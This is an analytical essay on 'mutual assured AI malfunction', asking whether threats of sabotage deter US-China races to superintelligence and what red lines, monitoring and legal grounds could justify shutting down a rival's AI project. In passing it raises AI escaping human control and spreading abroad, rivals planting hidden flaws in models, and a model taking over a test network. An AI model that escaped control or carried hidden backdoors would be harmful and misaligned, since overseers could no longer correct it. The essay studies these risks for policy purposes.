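Rival governments would need years to negotiate an agreed switch and build it into their chips. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues argued that the AI superpowers don't have to wait, because the threat of ordinary sabotage already puts them in a condition of mutual deterrence. Their argument has five steps:

1. A state with a large lead in AI could dominate its rivals or lose control of its AI, and either would threaten the rivals' survival.
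2. The rivals will see the danger in time to act.
3. They are able to disable the project.
4. They will accept the risks of doing so, because doing nothing would be worse.
5. Knowing this, no state will make a bid for dominance.

Wildeford and Delaney complained that it was unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. A defender of MAIM conceded the point in a reply to their essay and restated the prediction. He wrote that states can watch and cripple each other's large AI projects, and that a wide enough gap in capabilities would give them a reason to do so. That leaves open whether the threat of sabotage is actually restraining any government.

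### Able, willing and deterred

A state that can sabotage its rival's AI may be unwilling to, and even a willing state may fail to deter its rival. Barnett and Scher list three nuclear weapons programs that foreign states sabotaged, in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. The saboteurs were plainly able and willing, but each target carried on with its program. The cases are also weak evidence of what the United States or China would do to the other in peacetime, because Germany was already at war with its saboteurs, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States.

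Deterrence is working only if a government wants to make a bid for dominance, is capable of one, and holds back because it expects sabotage. The discovery of Chinese hackers in American power companies suggests that China could do some damage, but it is not evidence that China would attack an AI project or that anyone in Washington has slowed one down as a result.

### Whether a lead threatens survival

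In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to several critics of MAIM. They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. They say an American promise to use such power peacefully would not reassure Russia.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone will gain such a large lead. They write that AI had been advancing at a manageable pace, with China only about six months behind. They also think China could probably steal a leading American model, and that nuclear powers could probably protect enough weapons to retaliate. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that an attempt to disable a whole nuclear arsenal would probably miss some warheads, perhaps dozens.

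MAIM's defenders reply that the gap in capabilities matters more than the gap in time, because a lead of a few months could become an enormous advantage during an intelligence recursion. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counts the theft of model weights as sabotage because it narrows the capability gap. Theft would ease a rival's fear of being dominated, but not the fear that someone will lose control of the AI, since two states would then have the dangerous model. Delaney also points out that China has fewer chips, so it might fall behind even with the same model.

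A decisive American lead might still not threaten China's survival. Delaney distinguishes being sure to win a confrontation from being able to win it without heavy losses. Even if the United States were sure to win, it might leave China alone, because it would lose trade and resources in a confrontation and might expose its cities to any surviving warheads. But China's leaders would have to rely on that restraint for their country's survival, and the argument for MAIM depends only on their being unwilling to do so.

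### Whether rivals would see it coming

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. That is a fair defense of MAIM as a policy, but it does not support the claim that MAIM already exists, because a government that expects to hide its project until it is finished has little reason to fear sabotage.

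Even if China had an accurate account of an American project, it might not be alarmed. Delaney notes that tracking a rival's research is much easier than predicting what an unprecedented technology will do. He also reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Deterrence also depends on how fast the project advances. If it went too fast, China would have no time to respond, and if it went too slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. Delaney thinks that a transition lasting months to years would probably leave China enough time.

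David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, argues that the proposal's plan for getting inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to demand inspections of each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. But the threat is supposed to apply when a project crosses a red line, and without inspections a state may be unable to tell whether one has. Abecassis thinks a state might have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI to get inspectors in, which seems to have no precedent.

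Espionage could break this circle. Hendrycks and Khoja say security at most AI companies is so lax that a well-resourced state can already get at their information. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that such intelligence would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. But it might be reliable enough for covert sabotage, where a mistake would do less harm.

### Whether they would dare to act

A capable intelligence service could probably spoil a particular training run, though stopping a whole country's AI development would be much harder. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could also block the supply chain for the best AI chips for months or years. Delaney suggests that, instead of destroying anything, China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely say that it had, and the US military might then be afraid to rely on them. A false claim would take China almost no effort,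 but Washington would have the same reason to doubt it as any other boast about secret access.

A state's willingness to carry out sabotage is harder to establish than its ability, because it might be deterred by fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy, which said the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war.

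Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat to support MAIM. They observe that no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. They conclude that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. This may be right, but it also strengthens the case against MAIM. If fear of American retaliation protects the grid, it may also protect American AI datacenters, especially if Washington designates them as critical infrastructure.

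Another obstacle is that governments treat AI training as a normal commercial activity and an attack on a datacenter as an outrage. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in a 2025 critique. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that threatening to stop it is self-defense. They expect attitudes to change, noting that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. But they concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and a state deciding now whether to bomb a datacenter would have to reckon with that view.

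*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons both for and against expecting a state to risk war over a rival's AI. Officials with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might take that risk again to avoid a decisive disadvantage. According to the paper, this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were evidently improving itself very quickly. States might therefore become willing to act only late in a race, when they had the least time left to do so.

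### Whether the threat would stop a race

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that even a credible threat would work. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state that halts its AI development loses the program, which is about as bad as having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

The earlier worked example shows how strong this objection is. A state that raced for the smaller prize got 5 if it succeeded and −1 if its rival stopped it, while restraint was worth 3. With those values, racing and restraint are equally good when the chance of being stopped is one in three. If restraint leaves the state with some useful AI but is worth only 1, that chance has to be two in three. If restraint means giving up the whole program and is worth −1, racing is better unless the state is certain to be stopped.

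The objection is therefore strongest against a threat that demands a complete halt. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to aim their threats at especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that rivals have a reason to choose safer ones. A government could then avoid sabotage and keep most of the economic benefits of AI. It would still need some assurance that its rival was holding back too, since a state that expects to be overtaken gains much less from restraint.

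Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful against a rival that raced anyway. Other states could gradually escalate their sabotage, and the rival would have to spend money and effort protecting its datacenters. Ignoring every warning and offer to negotiate would make the rival's intentions clear and stronger measures easier to justify. They don't expect a state to race regardless of the consequences once it anticipates such a response.

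Slowing a dangerous project could be worthwhile, for example because it would allow more time for safety research. But if the project continues under sabotage, deterrence has failed, and the two states are in a contest of attrition, like the players in the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes.

Abecassis notes in MAIM's favor that governments often dislike gambling. In the worked example with the prize of 50, racing was still worth 17.36 on average despite a 64% chance of being stopped, but a cautious government might prefer a guaranteed 3. Abecassis doubts that governments can be relied on to be so cautious, because fear or ambition may lead them to take unusual risks. Private companies also do most of the work, so a government may regard leaving them alone as the safe course.

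Delaney estimates the odds that a version of the argument holds with China as the potential saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%, but it is sensitive to small changes, and raising each estimate to 80% would give 51%. It is also a forecast, and it includes cases in which China actually attacks, so the chance that the threat alone would be enough must be lower.

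### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation highly likely and find each missing or doubtful for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong standard because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens preemption, as in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The table shows which of the seven differences still matter if Hendrycks and Khoja are right.

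| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's view of AI | If sabotage is preemptive |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | AI advances gradually, with no obvious point at which to respond | Still a problem |
| Each side can see an attack coming | A state may hide its project, or a rival may misjudge the danger | Still a problem, because the rival must act before the project finishes |
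| The victim knows who attacked | A saboteur could disguise its identity | Less important |
| The means of retaliation survive an attack | Nobody knows whether they would | Less important for stopping a project, but it affects the incentive to strike first |
| Retaliation would almost certainly succeed | Sabotage is untested, and the victim could rebuild | Still a problem |
| Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves | AI might escape human control | Gives rivals another reason to act |
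| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet | Still a problem |

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM needs no attribution, because a developer has less reason to start a project that is likely to fail, whoever causes the failure. This is true of the decision to start a project, but not of the early, mild sabotage they also want states to use to warn a rival that it is going too far. A developer that doesn't know who sabotaged it won't know whose demands to meet, so a state that wants its sabotage to work as a warning has to give up some anonymity, and with it some protection from retaliation.

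Their better argument is that nuclear deterrence has lasted for decades even though events often strained its assumptions, so MAIM might not have to meet every condition either. It also would not have to last as long, because they hope only that it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect any such regime to be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving.

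Abecassis uses a checklist that applies to deterrence of any kind, including preemption:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. Its rival can monitor the red line.
3. The rival can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival is credibly able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival is credibly willing to.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the state would gain.
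7. The state responds to costs and benefits.

He thinks MAIM's main weakness is its lack of clear red lines that a rival can monitor. He also doubts that sabotage could do enough harm to outweigh a benefit as large as superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments could start with vague red lines and clarify them through continuing talks. Their reply describes how deterrence might develop, but showing that it already exists would take evidence that governments have threatened sabotage or behave as if they had heard such threats.

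### What the two governments have done

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state sabotaging a rival's frontier training. The best-known hostile acts are of other kinds. In August, American authorities disrupted a yearslong, China-backed hacking campaign against important industries and federal agencies (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). On December 5, International Business Times' *China Is Likely Behind Recent Cyber Attacks On CIA, FBI, USDA* (2026) reported that American officials suspected China-aligned hackers of breaching systems linked to the CIA, FBI and USDA, possibly with an AI-powered tool. Both cases suggest that the hackers were skilled and bold, but not that they were trying to stop American AI.

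Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that three American security agencies accuse Chinese AI companies of distilling American frontier models, which means collecting a model's answers and using them to train another model. Distillation is copying rather than sabotage, and it works only while the American model keeps running. A country that can narrow the gap by learning from its rival's models has less reason to shut them down.

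Public threats are scarce too. A former Obama administration official has raised the possibility of strikes on Chinese datacenters, but he does not speak for the government. Iran named OpenAI's planned site in the UAE as a potential target, though it did so during a war, not to restrain a competitor in AI. An American or Chinese threat against a rival's AI project would support Hendrycks and Khoja's argument, but the example they give is the American warning about cyberattacks on infrastructure.

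American leaders do not talk as if the threat of Chinese sabotage deterred them. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States will stay ahead of China. In mid-September 2026, after industry leaders spoke of the need to slow down, Trump announced a new agency called AI Force. According to Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, opponents of a voluntary slowdown fear its effect on competition with China. They treat China as a reason to keep going, but if Washington feared Chinese sabotage, China would be a reason to slow down.

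A government could promise to lead in AI while privately avoiding whatever it thought would provoke an attack, so slogans about winning don't prove a bid for dominance.

China appears more restrained, but there are simpler explanations than fear of sabotage. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. Mazarr finds that most reports on official thinking in Beijing agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They view the competition as gradual, and consider the spread of AI through the economy as important as having the best model. China also has far less computing power than the United States. Given these beliefs and its shortage of chips, China would probably behave much the same way even if nobody could sabotage its datacenters.

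Mazarr concludes that neither side seems to think the way MAIM predicts. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. He wrote this in early 2026, and both governments may privately discuss things they do not say in public.

Abecassis asks why no threats or sabotage are visible beyond export controls, which are an open attempt to slow a rival's AI. China has responded to the controls by building more of its own chips. It also urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 after the Chinese regulator raised the possibility of a remote off-switch. The UAE is splitting up its planned campus after Iran's attacks. None of the threats was tied to a demand for restraint in AI, so these cases don't directly test MAIM, but they suggest that governments first respond to vulnerability by reducing it.

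### Why the lack of sabotage proves little

If deterrence were working perfectly, no state would bid for dominance and no rival would have to sabotage the attempt. The world would look much the same if deterrence did not exist and neither the United States nor China had yet tried anything the other considered worth stopping, or if China was alarmed by American AI but too afraid of retaliation to act. Some sabotage may also have happened in secret, since a developer could mistake a corrupted model for one that had trained poorly.

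A year without visible sabotage is only weak evidence that MAIM is working. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that it is working. Suppose also that the chance of such a quiet year is 95% if MAIM is working and, for the reasons above, 85% if it isn't. After a quiet year, the observer should raise the estimate only from 20% to about 22%.

Other events would be much more informative, such as a government abruptly stopping its largest AI project soon after finding a rival's hackers in the project's systems. If the chance of seeing this in a given year was 10% with MAIM working and 1% without it, the same observer should raise their probability that MAIM is working from 20% to about 71%. But the government might have stopped only to clean its systems. If it resumed at full speed once the hackers were gone, it had probably stopped either because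 of the threat or just for the cleaning. If it left the project stopped and began talks with the rival, deterrence would be the more natural explanation.

The clearest evidence of deterrence would be a government that slows its AI development when its datacenters are more exposed to sabotage and speeds up when they are less exposed. A government that feared sabotage by its rival would have reason to speed up after moving its datacenters underground, while one that feared losing control of its AI would not. Official explanations would be less reliable. Delaney points out that an American government that gave in to Chinese threats might attribute the slowdown to its own safety concerns. Historians might learn the real reason only from internal records, long after the race was over.

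An openly declared intelligence recursion would test whether rival states are willing to act. If they knew about it, believed it was dangerous and still did nothing, MAIM's central prediction would be wrong. If they sabotaged it and the state running it then gave it up, they would have shown that they were able and willing to stop such a project, although the threat of sabotage would have failed to deter the attempt. Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have begun such a project, so their willingness to stop one remains untested.

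## Red lines that would justify a shutdown

A state that is able and willing to shut down a rival's AI project still has to decide what would justify doing so. A red line is usable only if it passes four tests:

1. The rival cannot reach the feared outcome without crossing the line.
2. The state can tell when the rival has crossed it.
3. The crossing leaves enough time to respond.
4. Both sides understand where the line is.

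States fear that a rival will use superintelligence to dominate others or will lose control of it. Three of the tests for a red line come from MIRI's checklist for deterrence. Timing is a separate test because a state may clearly see that a rival has crossed a red line, but too late to act.

### Six candidate lines

None of the lines that analysts have suggested passes all four tests.

| Candidate line | Must the rival cross it? | Can others see the crossing? | Is there time to respond? | Would both sides understand it? |
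|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | Probably | Poorly | Estimates run from days to years | Only in the extreme case |
| Training run above a set amount of computing | For now | Fairly well at large sites | Yes, if the state notices before the run ends | Yes |
| Dangerous capability found in testing | Probably | Only if the developer shares its results | Little, since the model already exists | Partly |
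| Hidden or fortified site | No | Fortification yes, a hidden site only once someone finds it | Often years for fortification | No, since the motive may be defensive |
| Refusal of inspection | No | Immediately | Usually | Only if the states have agreed to inspections |
| Advanced chip production | Perhaps no longer | Well | Years | Yes, if the states agree on a quota |

A computing threshold is the easiest red line to state, because it is a number. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a rule requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size before starting it. He thinks this threshold is defensible for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. But the number would go out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given result every year, then after three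 years a run at the threshold would achieve what had originally taken eight times as much computing. Developers can also improve a model after training, or let it reason for longer when it answers. The two states could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover smaller sites that are harder to detect.

A line based on dangerous capabilities is closer to what governments fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the examples of highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. But MIRI points out that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, so nobody may know the line has been crossed until the model is finished and easy to copy. States could also dispute what the wording covers. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened test network in every completed run, but nobody was defending the network, so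 it is unclear whether this counts as a highly sophisticated cyberattack.

Hiding a site, fortifying it and refusing inspection are warning signs, but a rival could build superintelligence without doing any of them. Iraq is a reason for caution about treating persistent hardening and refusal to negotiate as proof of hostile intentions, as Hendrycks and Khoja would. It obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors for much of the 1990s, and American and British leaders took this as a sign that it was hiding banned weapons, but their countries found no stockpiles after invading in 2003.

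MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacenters. Chip factories are easy to spot and take years to build, so a rival would have plenty of warning. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. It may also be too late for this line to work, because American companies already own many chips and might not need new ones to build the AI that China fears.

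Combining red lines would help distinguish violations from innocent activity. A very large training run is normal business, and a company may refuse visitors to protect its trade secrets. An undeclared run at a site whose owner had agreed to inspections and then stopped them would be much harder to explain innocently.

### Where the recursion line would fall in 2026

Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish an intelligence recursion from AI-assisted research, in which people still take part. The distinction has become less clear since they drew it in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In April, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI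 safety. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% and designed every experiment themselves, although the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People still chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. Anthropic says that AI capable of building its own successor does not exist yet.

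Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company would cross it if its models were improving twice as fast as before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation was plausibly the reason. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

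The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that progress was probably about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

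Anthropic seems to have had trouble determining where its own line was. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the company estimated earlier in the year that AI would have to speed up its staff roughly ten times more than it then did to double overall progress. Redwood argued that a much smaller speedup would be enough. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the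 catastrophic risk from them was low.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a later milestone: the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They estimated from METR's findings that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance by November.

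A government could reasonably put the recursion line in any of these places:

| Possible line | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI writes most of a developer's code | Anthropic had crossed it by May |
| AI agents carry out a research project after people set the problem and the scoring | Anthropic demonstrated this in April |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Anthropic may have crossed it |
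| A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | Lifland and colleagues expect this in 2027 |
| AI sets its own research goals and builds its successor | No company is publicly known to have done this |

The top two red lines are the easiest to confirm, but Anthropic crossed both publicly and no state is known to have responded with sabotage. A rival could hardly claim now that either had always been its red line. The bottom two would be more convincing reasons to act, but a satellite cannot detect them, because a datacenter looks much the same whether a person or a model chose the experiments it is running.

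Waiting for the last red line could leave a rival very little time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If that period lasted six months, and the rival needed three months to become confident and another to reach a decision, it would have two months left to act. If the period lasted three months, the rival would still be gathering evidence when the project finished.

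### Crossing a line in small steps

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling described a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no step is different enough from the last to justify punishing him. MIRI expects the same problem with AI, because the help that models give researchers increases gradually.

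Suppose AI does 80% of a company's research in January and the share rises by two percentage points a month, reaching 100% in November. A rival that would respond to a sudden jump of ten points never sees one. In any month, it would have to risk a war over a change of two points, and it could always wait another month for better evidence.

A state can partly avoid this trap by setting a limit on the total instead of reacting to the latest change. It would then act at, say, 90%, however slowly its rival reached that level. But this requires a quantity that both sides can measure, and METR could only narrow its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration to a range of 1.3 to 3, even with the company's cooperation.

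Alternatively, a state could draw the red line at an act that its rival either does or doesn't do, such as removing the rule that a person must approve each new training run. That would be easier to define than a percentage. But a company could keep the rule and have an employee approve every run in seconds.

A red line set at the full automation of research could also come too late. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A human team accelerated in this way might gain a decisive lead before reaching the red line.

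### What a rival can observe

In his AI Frontiers essay, Arnold argues that states will watch the wrong things. They can see chips, computing capacity and datacenters, but not the better algorithms, model designs and uses of data that also drive progress. He cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had needed much less infrastructure than American models. A state could therefore see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it was trying to build superintelligence, or miss a real attempt that depended on a new method.

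DeepSeek is weaker evidence for the second mistake than for the first. R1 brought a Chinese company closer to the American leaders but did not put it far ahead of them, and a project that aimed to get far ahead would probably still need a great deal of computing. Still, the surprise over R1 suggests that a rival may misjudge how much computing is enough.

Arnold also notes that American development is spread over at least a dozen organizations, each possibly with several sites. He thinks China has the easier task, because American companies have poor security and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate, although leading Chinese developers reveal a lot by publishing models. A spy who learns enough to judge how close a project is to superintelligence may also learn how to copy it. The target cannot tell whether a spy wants to assess the project or copy it, so it has reason to keep out all spies.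 A state trying to avoid sabotage might also plant false evidence that it is further behind than it is.

Daley's history of nuclear test-ban talks suggests that better instruments won't settle how much evidence is enough. Underground tests needed on-site inspections because seismologists could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley stresses that no scientist had calculated either. The talks failed to ban all tests, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground explosions.

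Daley describes a cycle that could make AI harder to monitor. A state limits what inspectors may see because it fears espionage. These limits leave doubt about whether it is complying, so opponents of an agreement demand more access, and more access makes espionage easier. AI speeds up the cycle because better software can detect a forbidden training run but can also infer trade or military secrets from the same records. Daley proposes monitoring that reveals whether a state has complied and as little else as possible. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

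Developers could make recursive self-improvement somewhat easier to detect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators verify its safety practices and monitor such figures. Beijing would have little reason to trust these figures alone, but it could compare them with its spies' reports. The figures may also become harder to produce, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

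### How many alarms would be real

Even good intelligence produces mostly false alarms if rivals rarely cross red lines. Suppose a state checks on its rival every month, and the rival crosses a red line in 5% of months. The state detects 90% of these crossings, but it also raises a false alarm in 10% of the other months. In 1,000 months, there would be 50 crossings, of which the state would detect 45. In the other 950 months, it would raise 95 false alarms. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32%, would be real.

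| Share of months with a real crossing | Alarms that are real if false alarms occur in 10% of other months | Alarms that are real if they occur in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 31% |
| 5% | 32% | 70% |
| 20% | 69% | 92% |

A state that attacked after every alarm in the main example would hit an innocent project about two times in three, but it might attack anyway. In the earlier hardening example, China lost 100 points if an American bid for dominance succeeded and 20 points if it attacked, and an attack on an exposed site worked 80% of the time. Attacking is then better than doing nothing whenever the chance of a real bid is above 25%. At 32%, the chance after an alarm in the main example, China would expect to lose about 26 points by attacking and 32 by doing nothing. If the risk of war raised the loss from attacking to 30 points, the chance would have to exceed 37.5%, and the same alarm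 would no longer justify an attack.

If a second source was as accurate as the first and independent of it, an alarm from both would be real 81% of the time. But a state that waited for both alarms would lose time and miss more real crossings, because both sources would have to detect them. Independence is also hard to achieve, since a satellite analyst and a customs official might both raise the alarm because of the same shipment of chips.

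False alarms also weaken the rival's reason for restraint. At a rate of 10% a month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any real crossing is 72%. In the earlier example of a remote datacenter, racing became the better choice once a restrained state expected more than a 17% chance of attack. If the monitoring state attacked after one in six of its false alarms, the chance of an attack within a year would exceed that figure.

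A single alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate further or demand an explanation, but a poor one to destroy a datacenter. A state could also respond with something reversible, such as withholding a chip license for a few weeks. These responses take time, so they suit an early red line, such as the start of a very large training run, much better than a recursion already under way.

### Precise lines and deliberate ambiguity

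Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague red lines by pointing out that many laws forbid "unreasonable" conduct without listing every example, and people still obey them. They consider tax law, one of the few areas that avoids such terms, especially fragile. They accept that a threat to sabotage "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone. If a red line is loosely defined, as with recursion, they would clarify it through talks or, if those failed, through early, limited sabotage.

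Ambiguity has an advantage, because a rival that knows exactly where the line is can go right up to it. But the effect of ambiguity depends on how much the rival would lose from sabotage. Suppose a rival gains one point for each percentage point of its research that it hands over to AI, keeps those gains even if someone sabotages it, and would lose 40 points from the sabotage. If the other state announces that it will act at 90%, the rival stops at 89%. If the other state names no figure, the rival may think the trigger is equally likely to be anywhere from 70% to 100%. Each percentage point past 70% then gains it one point but adds about 1.3 points of expected loss from sabotage, so it does best to stop at 70%.

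The result reverses if sabotage sets the rival back only 20 points. Each step past 70% then gains the rival one point and loses it about 0.7, so under the vague threat it does best to automate everything. The precise line would still hold it at 89%. This second case may be more realistic, since covert sabotage of AI would probably cause delays that a developer could recover from.

The comparison with law also leaves out the courts. When two people disagree about what is reasonable, a judge decides, and the decision guides everyone else. The United States and China have no such judge, so each would interpret a vague line in its own favor. An attack on a power grid, Hendrycks and Khoja's other example, is easier to recognize than a recursion because it causes a blackout. A company could move into a recursion gradually, without its own managers agreeing on when it began.

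An early act of sabotage is an unreliable way to communicate a red line, because even a victim that recognizes the sabotage may not know which of its activities provoked it. A state could instead be precise about what it objects to and vague about how it would respond. The rival would then know what to avoid, but could not calculate whether crossing the line was worth the punishment.

### Who would accept the justification

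A government can usually persuade itself that an attack is self-defense. Hendrycks and Khoja even argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, but this argument has little support in international law.

The United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, but the United States and China can each veto that. A state can also defend itself if an armed attack occurs. A training run is not an armed attack, even if its owner hopes to gain a military advantage from it. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that international law limits how heavily a state may arm itself only through rules the state has accepted. Because the Charter also bans threats, openly promising to bomb a rival's datacenter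 could be unlawful even if the bombing never happened.

Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The traditional test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, insisted that Britain show a need for self-defense that left "no moment for deliberation." A superintelligence that might exist in six months, and might then be used for an attack, would not meet that test. Some governments and scholars prefer a looser test, under which a threat is imminent if the state is about to lose its last chance to stop it. That test would make sabotage much easier to justify, but it would also let a frightened state attack on the basis of little more than a forecast.

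States have already used force against nuclear programs that they regarded as future threats. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor and called the attack self-defense. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously. In June 2025 the United States told the council that its strikes on Iranian nuclear sites were collective self-defense with Israel. Many international lawyers disputed this claim. A powerful state can evidently act on a justification that others reject. But Iran could do much less damage in retaliation than China or the United States could.

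The law is more lenient toward measures short of force. A state may normally refuse to sell chips or provide services unless it has promised otherwise. A covert cyberattack that destroys equipment probably counts as force, but lawyers disagree about whether one that only corrupts a model does. A state may also answer another's unlawful act with nonviolent measures that would otherwise be illegal. But without a treaty limiting AI, building a more powerful model generally breaks no rule, so it would not generally justify such measures.

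The legal case for a shutdown would be strongest if an AI had escaped its developer's control and was spreading abroad. A state can sometimes excuse a breach of its obligations by showing that it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. This plea of necessity does not excuse aggression, so it fits a limited cyber operation better than a missile strike. The state where the AI had escaped might also agree to the shutdown, since it would be in danger too.

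A rival is more likely to accept a justification if the same red line applies to both sides. This is a problem for Americans who want to strike Chinese datacenters to prevent AGI, because American developers are ahead. If Cotra is right that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, a red line set at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress would have given China grounds to act against an American company first. Washington would surely reject that reasoning, so it could not expect Beijing to accept it when a Chinese company reached the same point.

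To convince other governments that its rival had crossed a red line, a state would also have to show how it knew, and could lose the spy or network access that had provided the evidence. It could protect the source by keeping the evidence secret, but other governments would have to take its word that the danger was real.

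## Escalation after a shutdown

After a state shuts down its rival's AI datacenters, the rival may quietly repair the damage, retaliate in kind or start a war. Its choice will depend largely on whom it blames and what it expects to happen next.

### Rungs and thresholds

Strategists often picture a worsening conflict as a ladder. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published one in 1965 with 44 rungs and six thresholds. A threshold is a point, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon, that both sides would recognize and hesitate to cross.

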